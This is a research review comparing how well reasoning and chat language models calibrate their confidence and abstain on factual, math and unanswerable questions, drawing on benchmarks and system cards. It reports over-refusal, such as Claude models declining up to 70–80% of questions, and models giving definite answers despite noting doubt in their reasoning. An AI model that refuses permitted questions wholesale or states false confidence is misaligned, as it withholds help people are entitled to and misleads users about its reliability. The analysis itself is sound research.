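Psychologists have long called this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. People are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones because their confidence responds less to difficulty than their accuracy does. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test that can vary difficulty while keeping everything else the same. LifeEval gives a model a person's sex and the age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and estimates the probability that the guess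 is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American actuarial tables supply the true probability. A guess for a man who has already reached 80 is nearly certain to be within 20 years, but a guess for anyone is seldom within 1 year.

Five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, and six chat models had an average of 0.150. Accuracy can't explain the gap, because the two groups had similar average scores (54.2% and 52.8%). The chat group includes some small and old models, so the DeepSeek pair is a better comparison. It shows a similar gap, with an ECE of 0.031 for R1 and 0.124 for V3. The hard-easy effect also nearly disappeared in R1. For every 10 points of added difficulty, V3's overconfidence grew by about 8 points and R1's by about half a point.

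However, LifeEval is probably closer to math than to SimpleQA. A model that roughly knows how mortality rises with age can work out how likely a one-year window is to be right. The uncertainty comes from the question itself and doesn't depend on whether the model remembers a particular fact. The result supports the view that reasoning models are better at deriving a confidence, but it doesn't show whether they are better at judging how reliable their memory is.

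Studies from 2026 add newer models, but few pairs that differ only in reasoning training. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared average results for instruct and reasoning models on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SciQ, a set of science questions, and found only minor differences. It suggests this is because short questions need little multi-step reasoning. The finding conflicts with Yoon and colleagues' main result on TriviaQA but fits their results with free numbers, where differences in ECE were also small. On long-form science questions, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports no correlation between instruct models' stated confidence and their accuracy. It reports a slight improvement in reasoning models, mainly OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss family on difficult sets such as GPQA.

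Newer reasoning models can still be very overconfident on facts. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that Qwen3-14B, before any correction, had an ECE of 0.178 on one group of factual questions and 0.542 on another. This gap is another reason not to treat a model's calibration on facts as a single number.

In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were better calibrated on TriviaQA than on math and logic, the reverse of the usual order. The researchers asked each model for its confidence before and after it solved each problem. On logic, GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.483 beforehand, while Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 after, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. TriviaQA is an old dataset that is easy for frontier models, so difficulty could account for the reversal. The result still rules out a general rule that reasoning models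 are well calibrated on reasoning and badly calibrated on facts.

### What pairs of released models cannot show

Comparing R1-Distill-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct does not isolate the effect of reasoning training. R1-Distill-32B did not receive the assistant training used for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and a quarter of its 800,000 training examples did not involve long reasoning. If the two differ in stated confidence on facts, the cause may be the reasoning traces, the other 200,000 examples, or something in the instruct model's preference training. Results from the two models that started from instruct models make the last explanation unlikely for refusals. Zeng and colleagues report only refusal counts for those two models, not ECE or AUROC, so preference training could still explain a difference in calibration.

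The DeepSeek result is even harder to interpret. R1 is the only reasoning model in the study by Zeng and colleagues that is much better calibrated on facts than its counterpart, but it is also by far the largest, has the most factual knowledge and went through the most training stages. Zeng and colleagues attribute the result to scale and reinforcement learning together. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) supports a role for training. Models that had both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards generally hallucinated less on factual questions, while distillation alone, or reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning, made hallucination worse. But size may also contribute to these differences, because many of the models with the full pipeline are large and the distilled versions of R1 are all much smaller than R1. Yoon and colleagues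 also found that reasoning models' advantage in Brier score on NonambigQA grew with model size.

DeepCoder and Skywork avoid most of these problems because each is an existing reasoning model with one more stage of reinforcement learning. Their results on transfer to facts differ. On the shared questions, ECE fell by 0.04 with math training and by less than 0.01 with code training, while AUROC on SimpleQA rose by 0.004 and 0.019, respectively. Yoon and colleagues found that the same Skywork model had a slightly higher ECE than R1-Distill-32B on both of their factual sets, by 0.01 and 0.02, about as much as the figures vary when they resample the questions. The recovery that Zeng and colleagues attribute to reinforcement learning at this scale is therefore based on one model, and Yoon and colleagues didn't find it when they tested that model.

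A better design would start from one model, apply each kind of training separately, and test every version on both math and facts. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) applies reasoning supervised fine-tuning (SFT), reinforcement learning, and on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model scores text written by the model being trained, separately to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but tests the results only on math. On-policy distillation gave the best estimate of difficulty before reasoning began, SFT gave the best signal for when to stop, and reinforcement learning gave the best confidence for choosing among finished answers. The paper measured confidence from token probabilities instead of the model's own statements.

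## What released systems do on factual benchmarks

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which describes the company's safety tests, reports hallucination rates on PersonQA of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. Compared with PersonQA, the increase over o1 on SimpleQA was smaller for o3 and slightly larger for o4-mini.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Right among attempts |
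|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 52% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 49% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 20% |

The last two columns assume that OpenAI's accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all questions. The card doesn't say this outright, and it describes both tests as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. But shares of attempted answers would add up to 100%, and o1's two PersonQA rates add up to only 63%. Accuracy could also be a share of all questions and the hallucination rate a share of attempts, which would mean o1 declined 16% of SimpleQA questions. If both are shares of all questions, it declined 9%, almost exactly what Wei and colleagues measured for o1-preview, an early version of o1. The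 table's assumption is therefore probably right. Under either reading, o1 declined far more PersonQA questions than o3 did (37% against 8% under the table's assumption, 44% against 12% under the alternative).

From o1 to o3, the share of PersonQA questions left unanswered fell by 29 points, while right answers rose by 12 points and wrong answers by 17. Much of the rise in wrong answers therefore comes from o3 declining fewer questions. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 had answered, it was right on about 41% of the additional questions it answered. R1-Distill-32B was right on only 3.7% of the questions it answered that its instruct counterpart had declined, though the tests were different. If a wrong answer harms the user more than about 0.7 times as much as a right answer helps, o1 is the better model on PersonQA, and otherwise o3 is. OpenAI wrote that o3 makes more claims overall,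 and so makes more accurate claims and more false ones, but that it needed more research to understand the cause.

o1 was right more often when it did answer, but this doesn't prove that it was better at judging its own memory. Accuracy among attempts normally drops when a model starts attempting harder questions. To compare self-knowledge, one would have to let o3 decline its least confident 37% and see how many of its remaining answers were right, which OpenAI's figures don't allow.

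o4-mini's result has a different explanation. It declined twice as many PersonQA questions as o3 and still got more wrong, so it must have known less. OpenAI says it expected this because smaller models have less world knowledge.

These figures don't isolate the effect of reasoning training, because OpenAI trained all three models in the table with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The contrast between o1 and o3 shows only that two models trained in this general way can differ a lot in how often they decline to answer.

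A hallucination rate mixes what a model knows, how willing it is to guess, and how well it can tell which of its answers are wrong. Three very different models could all have a rate of 30%:

- Model A answers every question and gets 70% right.
- Model B would get 40% right if it answered everything, but it declines half of the questions at random. It ends up with 20% right and 30% wrong.
- Model C knows as much as model B but declines only 30% of the questions, all of which it would have missed. It keeps its 40% of right answers and gets 30% wrong.

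Only model C's refusals show self-knowledge. A change in the hallucination rate is hard to interpret without the share of correct answers, and assessing self-knowledge also requires a separate measure of confidence.

### The first o1 models and GPT-4o

OpenAI's first reasoning models had moved in the opposite direction from o3. The following results from Wei and colleagues date from 2024.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Right among attempts |
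|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.0% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 44.5% |

o1-preview got 12.7 points fewer questions wrong than GPT-4o. About 8 of those points were additional refusals and the rest were additional right answers. For o1-mini, refusals account for the whole improvement over GPT-4o-mini. These refusals seem to have been well chosen. If o1-mini knew as much as GPT-4o-mini and had declined questions at random, its share of right answers would have fallen from 8.6% to about 6.2%. It actually got 8.1%, so most of the questions it declined were probably ones it would have missed.

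How a developer trains a model to handle uncertainty can evidently matter more than whether the model reasons, so these results don't establish that reasoning makes models more cautious. Neither Claude model in the table is a reasoning model, yet both declined to answer far more often than o1-preview. Among models without reasoning training, the share of unattempted questions ranged from 1% to 75%, a wider range than the difference between either OpenAI reasoning model and its counterpart.

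Wei and colleagues also tested calibration, using both stated confidence and repeated answers. Higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but stated confidence was too high for all the models. o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o-mini, which matches earlier findings on model size. They plotted these results but gave no ECE, so there is no exact figure for how much better calibrated o1-preview was.

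When the models answered each question 100 times, o1-preview was the best calibrated. Its accuracy roughly matched the frequency of its most common answer. For example, dates that it gave in about 70 of 100 attempts would be right about 70% of the time.

This suggests that how often o1-preview repeated an answer was a better guide to the reliability of its memory than its stated confidence, which was too high. But Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching the text, which can separate two wordings of the same answer and make a model look less consistent than it is. If a model repeats its errors too often, this may make it look somewhat better calibrated than it is. The result also comes from a comparison of a few models, so it can't show that reasoning training made o1-preview's answers more informative.

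### Refusing and guessing

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (OpenAI, 2025) covers Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, o3, o4-mini and two models without reasoning training, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI left reasoning on for the Claude models in most tests and ran the factual tests without browsing or any other access to outside information.

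One of these tests uses prompts about real people, such as requests for a short biography or a date for an infobox. OpenAI checks the responses against Wikidata and counts a response as a hallucination if any detail is wrong. The Claude models rarely hallucinated, but only because they declined so often. o3 and o4-mini declined almost ten times less often. o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct responses as the Claude models, but also many more false ones. OpenAI judged that GPT-4o did best on this test, and that GPT-4.1 also did better than its two reasoning models.

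Nearly all OpenAI models, reasoning or not, answered nearly every SimpleQA question. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 again declined many, with refusal rates as high as 70% across the factual tests. Yet the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. OpenAI takes Claude's refusals as a sign that the models are aware of their uncertainty, but the similar ratios don't show whether they are. Claude may know less than o3 and have picked out the questions it could answer, or it may know as much as o3 and have declined almost at random.

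A later result favors the first explanation. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored models on every SimpleQA question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about 30% right, with or without thinking. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, would probably have scored no higher. o3 gets about as many SimpleQA questions right as wrong, so Sonnet 4's similar ratio means that it was right on roughly half of the questions it answered. To reach that ratio, it must have declined many questions that it would have missed.

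The results by topic also show some coarse selectivity. Both Claude models declined about a third of the history questions. On music, which was much harder for all the models, Opus 4 declined 62% and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. Opus 4 was right on half of the music questions it answered, while Sonnet 4 was right on only a quarter, despite declining more. Sonnet 4 seems to have learned that it is unreliable on music without being able to tell which facts it had right.

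Some refusals were about privacy rather than uncertainty. OpenAI describes a question about the building where the Indian YouTuber Dhruv Rathee got married. Opus 4 named the palace correctly, while Sonnet 4 declined to answer on privacy grounds. A refusal rate therefore partly measures a developer's policy on personal information, particularly on tests about people.

OpenAI suggests that its models guess so much in these tests because it optimized them assuming they could browse. A model that normally looks up facts such as wedding dates gets little training in judging whether it remembers them. This explanation is plausible for o3 and o4-mini, which use search within their chain of thought, but OpenAI reports no experiment that tests it. GPT-4o already gave an answer to 99% of SimpleQA questions in 2024, so frequent guessing can also have other causes.

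According to OpenAI, SimpleQA is almost trivial for current models with browsing. This implies that the system card's figures for o3 come from runs without search, since 49% accuracy would otherwise be very low. Scores with and without search aren't comparable, because a model that can search needs to recognize a good source and can do well without being able to gauge its own recall.

### Stated confidence on math and on facts

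Refusals give only a yes or no for each question, so stated confidence is a better test of whether frontier models judge their own accuracy less well on facts. Wu and colleagues asked released models for a confidence score on both BeyondAIME and SimpleQA, to compare them with a model they had trained. Of the frontier models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro appear in both sets of results. The last column of the table is the Brier score a model would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

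| Test | Model | Accuracy | smECE | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 0.208 | 0.218 |
| BeyondAIME | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 | 0.387 | 0.248 |
| BeyondAIME | o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.164 | 0.738 | 0.241 | 0.249 |
| BeyondAIME | gpt-oss-120b | 43.6% | 0.419 | 0.703 | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| BeyondAIME | GLM-4.5 | 53.2% | 0.440 | 0.519 | 0.449 | 0.249 |
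| SimpleQA | GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.178 | 0.246 |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 | 0.436 | 0.248 |
| SimpleQA | Grok-4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 | 0.327 | 0.250 |
| SimpleQA | GLM-4.6 | 20.6% | 0.377 | 0.739 | 0.310 | 0.164 |

GPT-5 did better on facts than on math by every confidence measure in the table. Higher accuracy can't explain this, because its accuracy was 24 points lower on SimpleQA. Its stated confidence there averaged at most about 54%, so it must often have given low numbers. On math, its Brier score was only slightly better than if it had said 68% every time. On SimpleQA, it did much better than it would have with a constant confidence, and no other model in the SimpleQA rows beat a constant.

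BeyondAIME has only 100 problems, so the math figures are imprecise. If GPT-5 answered each problem once, the standard error of its AUROC is about 0.05. The difference of 0.13 between the two tests is probably real, though it could be much smaller. The questions also differ. BeyondAIME's are all very hard, while SimpleQA's cover topics of varying obscurity, so a model can raise its AUROC there by reporting more confidence on well-known subjects.

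Gemini 2.5 Pro allows an unusually clean comparison because its accuracy was almost identical on the two tests. Its smECE was also nearly the same, but its AUROC fell from 0.70 on math to 0.56 on facts. A model with Gemini's accuracy that assigned 100% confidence to every SimpleQA answer would have an smECE and a Brier score of 0.455. Gemini had 0.451 and 0.436, so it was close to assigning full confidence to every answer, even though almost half were wrong.

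These two models show that not every reasoning model's confidence is less reliable on facts than on math. They also show that a more accurate model's confidence can be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gemini had the highest SimpleQA accuracy in the table but the lowest AUROC, which measures this separation. GLM-4.6 had the lowest accuracy, but its AUROC was higher than Gemini's and Grok-4's. Its smECE was still high because its confidence was far too high overall.

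Wu and colleagues tested GLM-4.5 on math (AUROC 0.52) and GLM-4.6 on facts (AUROC 0.74), so the difference in scores could come from the change of version, the change of test, or both. Grok-4 has no math result to compare.

In Wu and colleagues' table, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was about as badly calibrated on BeyondAIME as Gemini, and its AUROC was no better. Not all of OpenAI's reasoning models, then, share the better calibration of GPT-5 and o4-mini. This casts doubt on the paper's conclusion, drawn from the math results, that only OpenAI's models can currently report their confidence accurately without the kind of training it proposes.

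GPT-5's result also isn't evidence that calibration transfers from math to facts. OpenAI says it worked on reducing hallucinations in GPT-5, especially on complex and open-ended questions. That work could have improved the model's confidence on facts without any transfer from math. o4-mini is well calibrated on BeyondAIME and guesses heavily on SimpleQA, but Wu and colleagues don't report its stated confidence on SimpleQA. It might have guessed in OpenAI's tests while being able to say, if asked, that it was guessing.

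### Leaderboards and later system cards

The F-score, the measure most often used to rank models on factual recall, does not reveal Gemini's overconfidence. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues reported an F-score of 55.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest of the models they tested. A model that answers every question has an F-score equal to its accuracy, and Gemini's score is close to the 54.5% accuracy that Wu and colleagues found on the original set. GPT-5 ranked lower, although its confidence was far more informative. Informative confidence improves a model's F-score only if the model uses it to decide which questions to decline, and even then the model can score higher by guessing when its odds of being right are fairly low.

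Published figures for 2026 models tend to cover refusals and errors more than stated confidence. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of the questions wrong on ECLeKTic, a multilingual factual benchmark. This was the lowest share among the models compared. It answered "Unsure" on another 55.2%. If every other response was right, it got 32.7% of all questions right and 73% of those it attempted.

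These figures don't establish that the model's behavior is well calibrated, although the summary describes it that way. A model could produce the same figures by recognizing what it didn't know or by declining far too often. Distinguishing the two would require knowing how often it would have been right on the questions it marked "Unsure". The low error rate does show that a recent frontier model need not guess, whereas the 2025 results for o3 could suggest that guessing is unavoidable in a strong reasoning model.

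The same card reports a test of whether models point out false premises in questions. Mythos Preview did so 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures aren't comparable with those in its earlier cards.

OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that graders, datasets and other details change between cards. Comparing hallucination rates across successive cards is therefore a poor way to find a trend, even within one company. The o1 row in the 2025 card is more useful because OpenAI tested o1 alongside its successors. The seven safety points at the start of the 2026 card cover matters such as cybersecurity, alignment and monitoring, but not factual recall.

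### Things that do not exist

SimpleQA questions have answers that a model may or may not remember. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) test the limits of memory differently, by asking about things that don't exist. They recombined parts of real names to make more than 60,000 invented ones, including the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" and the field "entermolecule chemistry". They kept a name only if it had no exact match in Dolma, a public text collection of more than 2 trillion tokens.

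Some of their prompts ask whether the invented thing exists, while others assume it does and ask what it means, when it began or where it took place. Any response that doesn't abstain counts as a hallucination, so lucky guesses can't lower the rate as they can on SimpleQA. The table gives rates on about 1,000 invented terms.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
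| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 9% | 67% | 43% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 2% | 41% | 31% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 2% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (instruct) | 6% | 11% | 6% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 12B (instruct) | 33% | 87% | 69% | 85% |

R1-Distill-32B accepted an invented term as real in only 9% of cases when asked whether it existed, but explained its meaning in 67% when asked what it meant. The model apparently had some evidence that the term was unfamiliar but didn't use it when the question presupposed that the term was real. As with the difference between o1-preview's repeated answers and its stated confidence, how much uncertainty the model shows depends on how it is asked. But a model that denied the existence of everything obscure would also do well on the direct question. Comparing invented names with real ones would test for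 this, but Jung and Gonen's comparison of eight models didn't include R1-Distill-32B or gpt-oss-20b.

The instruct models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B abstained most on invented names, but they also abstained more than other models on common real names, so part of their good score comes from declining to answer in general.

Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models hallucinate more than models without reasoning, but they didn't test the pairs of models needed to show it. They tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B without Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the Qwen2.5 model they did include is much smaller. Gemma 3, which hallucinated the most in their table, is an instruct model. Larger models didn't always hallucinate less, since Qwen3-32B hallucinated more than Qwen3-14B. They also tested gpt-oss-20b at different levels of reasoning effort, and it hallucinated less when it reasoned more. However,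 at medium effort it often ran out of tokens before answering, and Jung and Gonen counted only finished responses, so the rates for low and medium effort may not cover the same questions.

Invented names are still a reasonable stand-in for obscure facts. Across 64 combinations of model, prompt and type of name, abstention on invented names correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare real names, but only at 0.32 with abstention on common ones. Search changes the task here too. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstain correctly after a web search, probably because the search finds nothing. If so, their abstention doesn't show that they can recognize what they don't know without searching.

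### Questions that leave something out

*AbstentionBench*, by Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, covers a broader range of questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Its 20 datasets include questions with false premises, no known answer, outdated information or missing details. One question is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with the dog's weight left out. For math and science, the researchers took problems from existing benchmarks and deleted everything before the final question. They measured recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

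One study compared R1-Distill-Llama-70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1-32B with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Each reasoning model was fine-tuned from the instruct model it was compared with, so these pairs isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning on reasoning better than most comparisons of released models. Abstention fell by 24% on average with reasoning fine-tuning. When a question left out a necessary detail, the reasoning models often invented it and gave a definite answer.

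The researchers cut off the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and forced an answer, but this limit is unlikely to be the cause, because s1.1 did no worse at abstaining when they cut it off earlier, and on one dataset it did better. The grading is a more serious concern. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether each response counted as abstention, and it agreed with human labels in 88% of a sample.

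The effect does not hold consistently in OpenAI's models. GPT-4o had one of the two best average scores, and o1 beat it on some sets of false-premise questions but not overall. On SimpleQA, however, o1-preview declined to answer nine times as often as GPT-4o. A model's tendency to decline when it doesn't remember a date seems to be separate from its tendency to decline when a question lacks a number, and training on answerable math problems gives it no practice at either.

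The researchers also read the reasoning traces, which contained more expressions of uncertainty than the final answers did. The models often went on to give a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to explicitly refuse when it isn't. So on questions with missing information, at least part of the failure is that models don't act on problems they have noticed. A system prompt that described when to abstain raised abstention in both kinds of model without making them much more likely to decline answerable questions, so the models already had some ability to tell when to abstain.

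## Changing how much, and how, one model reasons

A difference in calibration between two released models can come from any part of their training. Researchers can avoid this problem by running one model twice, with more reasoning in one run than in the other. Both runs use the same weights, and so the same stored facts, so any change in the model's confidence should come from the text it wrote before answering.

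This method doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning. Some models have separate modes for long and short reasoning and may have learned to behave differently in each. Others always reasoned at length during training, so any poor calibration when their reasoning is cut off could come partly from the unfamiliar setting.

### Thinking on and off

Alibaba's Qwen3-32B has a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, and an empty thinking block at the start of the response switches long reasoning off. Yoon and colleagues' prompt still asks for step-by-step reasoning, so the model writes a short chain of thought even in non-thinking mode. Their main results can't be used to compare the modes, because the figures for thinking mode duplicate those of QwQ, but two further tests have separate figures for Qwen3. In one, the model chose a verbal label such as "Highly likely" with no probability attached,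 and in the other it stated a number freely. Each cell below lists thinking off first, then thinking on.

| Answer format | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | TriviaQA | 71.7%, 74.2% | 0.169, 0.079 | 0.673, 0.778 |
| Label only | NonambigQA | 51.0%, 51.6% | 0.370, 0.246 | 0.600, 0.710 |
| Free number | TriviaQA | 70.7%, 74.2% | 0.238, 0.169 | 0.739, 0.808 |
| Free number | NonambigQA | 50.9%, 51.7% | 0.379, 0.380 | 0.659, 0.725 |

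Thinking raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.11 in every row, with little change in accuracy. This suggests that long reasoning itself can help a model rank its answers to factual questions, and it is stronger evidence than any comparison of separate models. The improvement in ECE depended on the format, as it did between separate models. With free numbers, ECE improved only on TriviaQA, where the 3.5-point gain in accuracy could explain about half of the improvement.

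Both of these question sets are fairly easy. On SimpleQA, Zeng and colleagues found almost no difference in AUROC between reasoning and instruct models. Wu and colleagues did find a difference when they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA with and without thinking. With thinking, accuracy barely changed (from 29.9% to 30.8%), but smECE fell from 0.318 to 0.200 and AUROC rose from 0.748 to 0.783. If they used all 4,326 questions, the rise in AUROC is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, though small.

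Most of Claude's improvement was in the level of its confidence. Its average confidence was at most 62% without thinking and at most 51% with it. Its Brier score fell from 0.284 to 0.214, about what it would have scored by stating 31% confidence every time. Wu and colleagues also calculated how often a 50% confidence cutoff would correctly keep a right answer or withhold a wrong one. Thinking raised that share from 54% to 66%, but withholding every answer would have been right 69% of the time.

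### Confidence partway through the trace

Yoon and colleagues also stopped models in the middle of their reasoning and made them give an answer and a confidence. On a TriviaQA-style question about which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500, R1-Distill-32B correctly answered Cleisthenes wherever they stopped it. Its confidence rose when the fact that Cleisthenes had created the council appeared in the trace, dropped when Pericles came up as an alternative, and rose again when Pericles was ruled out.

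To test this systematically, they cut traces on TriviaQA and NonambigQA at 11 points, from 0% to 100% of their length. In the reasoning models, calibration improved fairly steadily along the trace. With each tenth of the trace, AUROC rose by about 0.01 for R1-Distill-32B and by more than 0.02 for GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep. The non-reasoning models, using ordinary chain of thought, showed no such trend. On NonambigQA, their Brier score was best before they had started reasoning and worse by the end.

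Rising accuracy explains part of the trend in some models. GLM-Z1's accuracy on TriviaQA rose by about 9 points over the whole trace, while its ECE fell by about 0.16. R1-Distill-32B gained only 3 points of accuracy, and its ECE fell by about 0.07. The trend was weaker for Qwen3 in thinking mode, whose AUROC rose by about 0.05 over the trace, less than the gain from switching thinking on. Part of the switch's effect may therefore come from differences in how the model behaves in the two modes.

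### Removing parts of the trace

To find out which parts of the reasoning matter, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite R1-Distill-32B's traces, then asked R1-Distill-32B for its answer and confidence again. One version removed hedging phrases such as "I think" and "maybe". Another kept only the steps that support the final answer, leaving out alternatives and second thoughts. They also tried removing the model's assessment of its own confidence, and removing the whole trace.

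| Trace | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| No confidence assessment | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| No hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| No exploration | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
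| No trace | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Without exploration, the model became much more overconfident. Its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, which is slightly worse than with no trace, and its AUROC fell from 0.782 to 0.734. Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and backtracking contribute most to calibration.

The loss of AUROC is less certain than it looks. GPT-4.1 received only the part of the trace before the model's assessment of its confidence, so the rewritten traces seem to lack that assessment too. If so, the fair baseline is the second row of the table. Compared with that row, removing exploration lowers AUROC by 0.03 on TriviaQA and raises it by 0.01 on NonambigQA, while ECE still rises by 0.10 and 0.15 respectively. Exploration therefore seems mainly to lower the model's confidence. Much of the improvement in ranking remains without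 it, since AUROC is still higher than with no trace.

The edits also overlap. In one published trace about the Order of the Elephant, Denmark's highest order, the model considers Sweden and Norway and expresses uncertainty several times. With the exploration removed, the trace just states that the order belongs to Denmark, so the expressions of doubt are gone too. Removing only the hedging phrases raises ECE on TriviaQA from 0.063 to 0.109, about halfway to 0.161. R1-Distill-32B's stated confidence evidently depends a good deal on how doubtful the preceding text sounds.

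Oddly, removing the hedging phrases also produced the highest AUROC in the table. After this edit, the model stated almost only two confidence levels on TriviaQA, 95% and 65%, and its answers at 95% were mostly right. Yoon and colleagues think that using only two levels gave it an advantage. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 added knowledge of its own when it rewrote the traces. In the Danish example, it turned "I don't recall any orders named Elephant from those countries" into a flat statement that there are none. If it was more likely to write such statements when they were true, the rewritten traces contained information that R1-Distill-32B didn't have. In a manual check, 91 of 100 traces without hedging phrases met the criteria, but this doesn't rule out a subtle leak of knowledge from GPT-4.1.

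### Examples in the prompt and forced length

Models not trained to reason can also benefit from this kind of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues prompted three instruct models with three of R1-Distill-32B's traces on other TriviaQA questions as examples to imitate. Each cell lists the result without examples, then the result with them.

| Model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
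|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.135, 0.091 | 0.714, 0.784 | 0.309, 0.269 | 0.658, 0.696 |
| GLM-4 | 0.150, 0.029 | 0.631, 0.796 | 0.338, 0.126 | 0.573, 0.715 |
| EXAONE-3.5 | 0.118, 0.096 | 0.712, 0.798 | 0.326, 0.279 | 0.670, 0.759 |

Every figure improved, though accuracy changed by at most 3 points. GLM-4 with examples had a lower ECE on NonambigQA than GLM-Z1, the reasoning model in the same family (0.126 against 0.209). So reasoning training isn't necessary for the better calibration that Yoon and colleagues found when they compared models.

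The baseline makes the gains look larger than they are. In it, the models give their confidence in a second turn, which gave these three models a lower AUROC than giving everything at once. Qwen2.5-32B had an AUROC of 0.720 on NonambigQA with the single-turn prompt and no examples, but 0.696 with examples. The other five AUROC gains and all six ECE gains remain when the single-turn prompt is the baseline. The experiment also had no control with three examples of ordinary short reasoning, so some of the benefit may come from seeing worked examples of any kind.

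Forcing a reasoning model to reason for longer did not consistently improve its Brier score on NonambigQA. When the model was about to stop, Yoon and colleagues appended "Wait," to its trace and let it continue, for several rounds. They suggest that calibration depends more on the quality of the reasoning than on its quantity.

### Turning up the effort

The largest study of reasoning length on factual questions measured answers and refusals instead of stated confidence. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models without search. To vary reasoning length, they changed the effort setting for OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini, changed the token budget for Gemini and Claude, and appended "Wait" to the reasoning trace for the R1-Distill and Qwen3 models. The questions came from SimpleQA, FACTS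 Parametric (another set of factual questions) and FRAMES, where a model has to combine several facts.

Zhao and colleagues prompted most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because those models declined more than 80% of the questions when given it.

More reasoning rarely improved accuracy. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort, but its accuracy stayed almost the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro gained over 6 points on SimpleQA when their reasoning budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but the 256-token budget had often cut them off before they finished reasoning. Raising the budget to 2,048 tokens brought no further gain.

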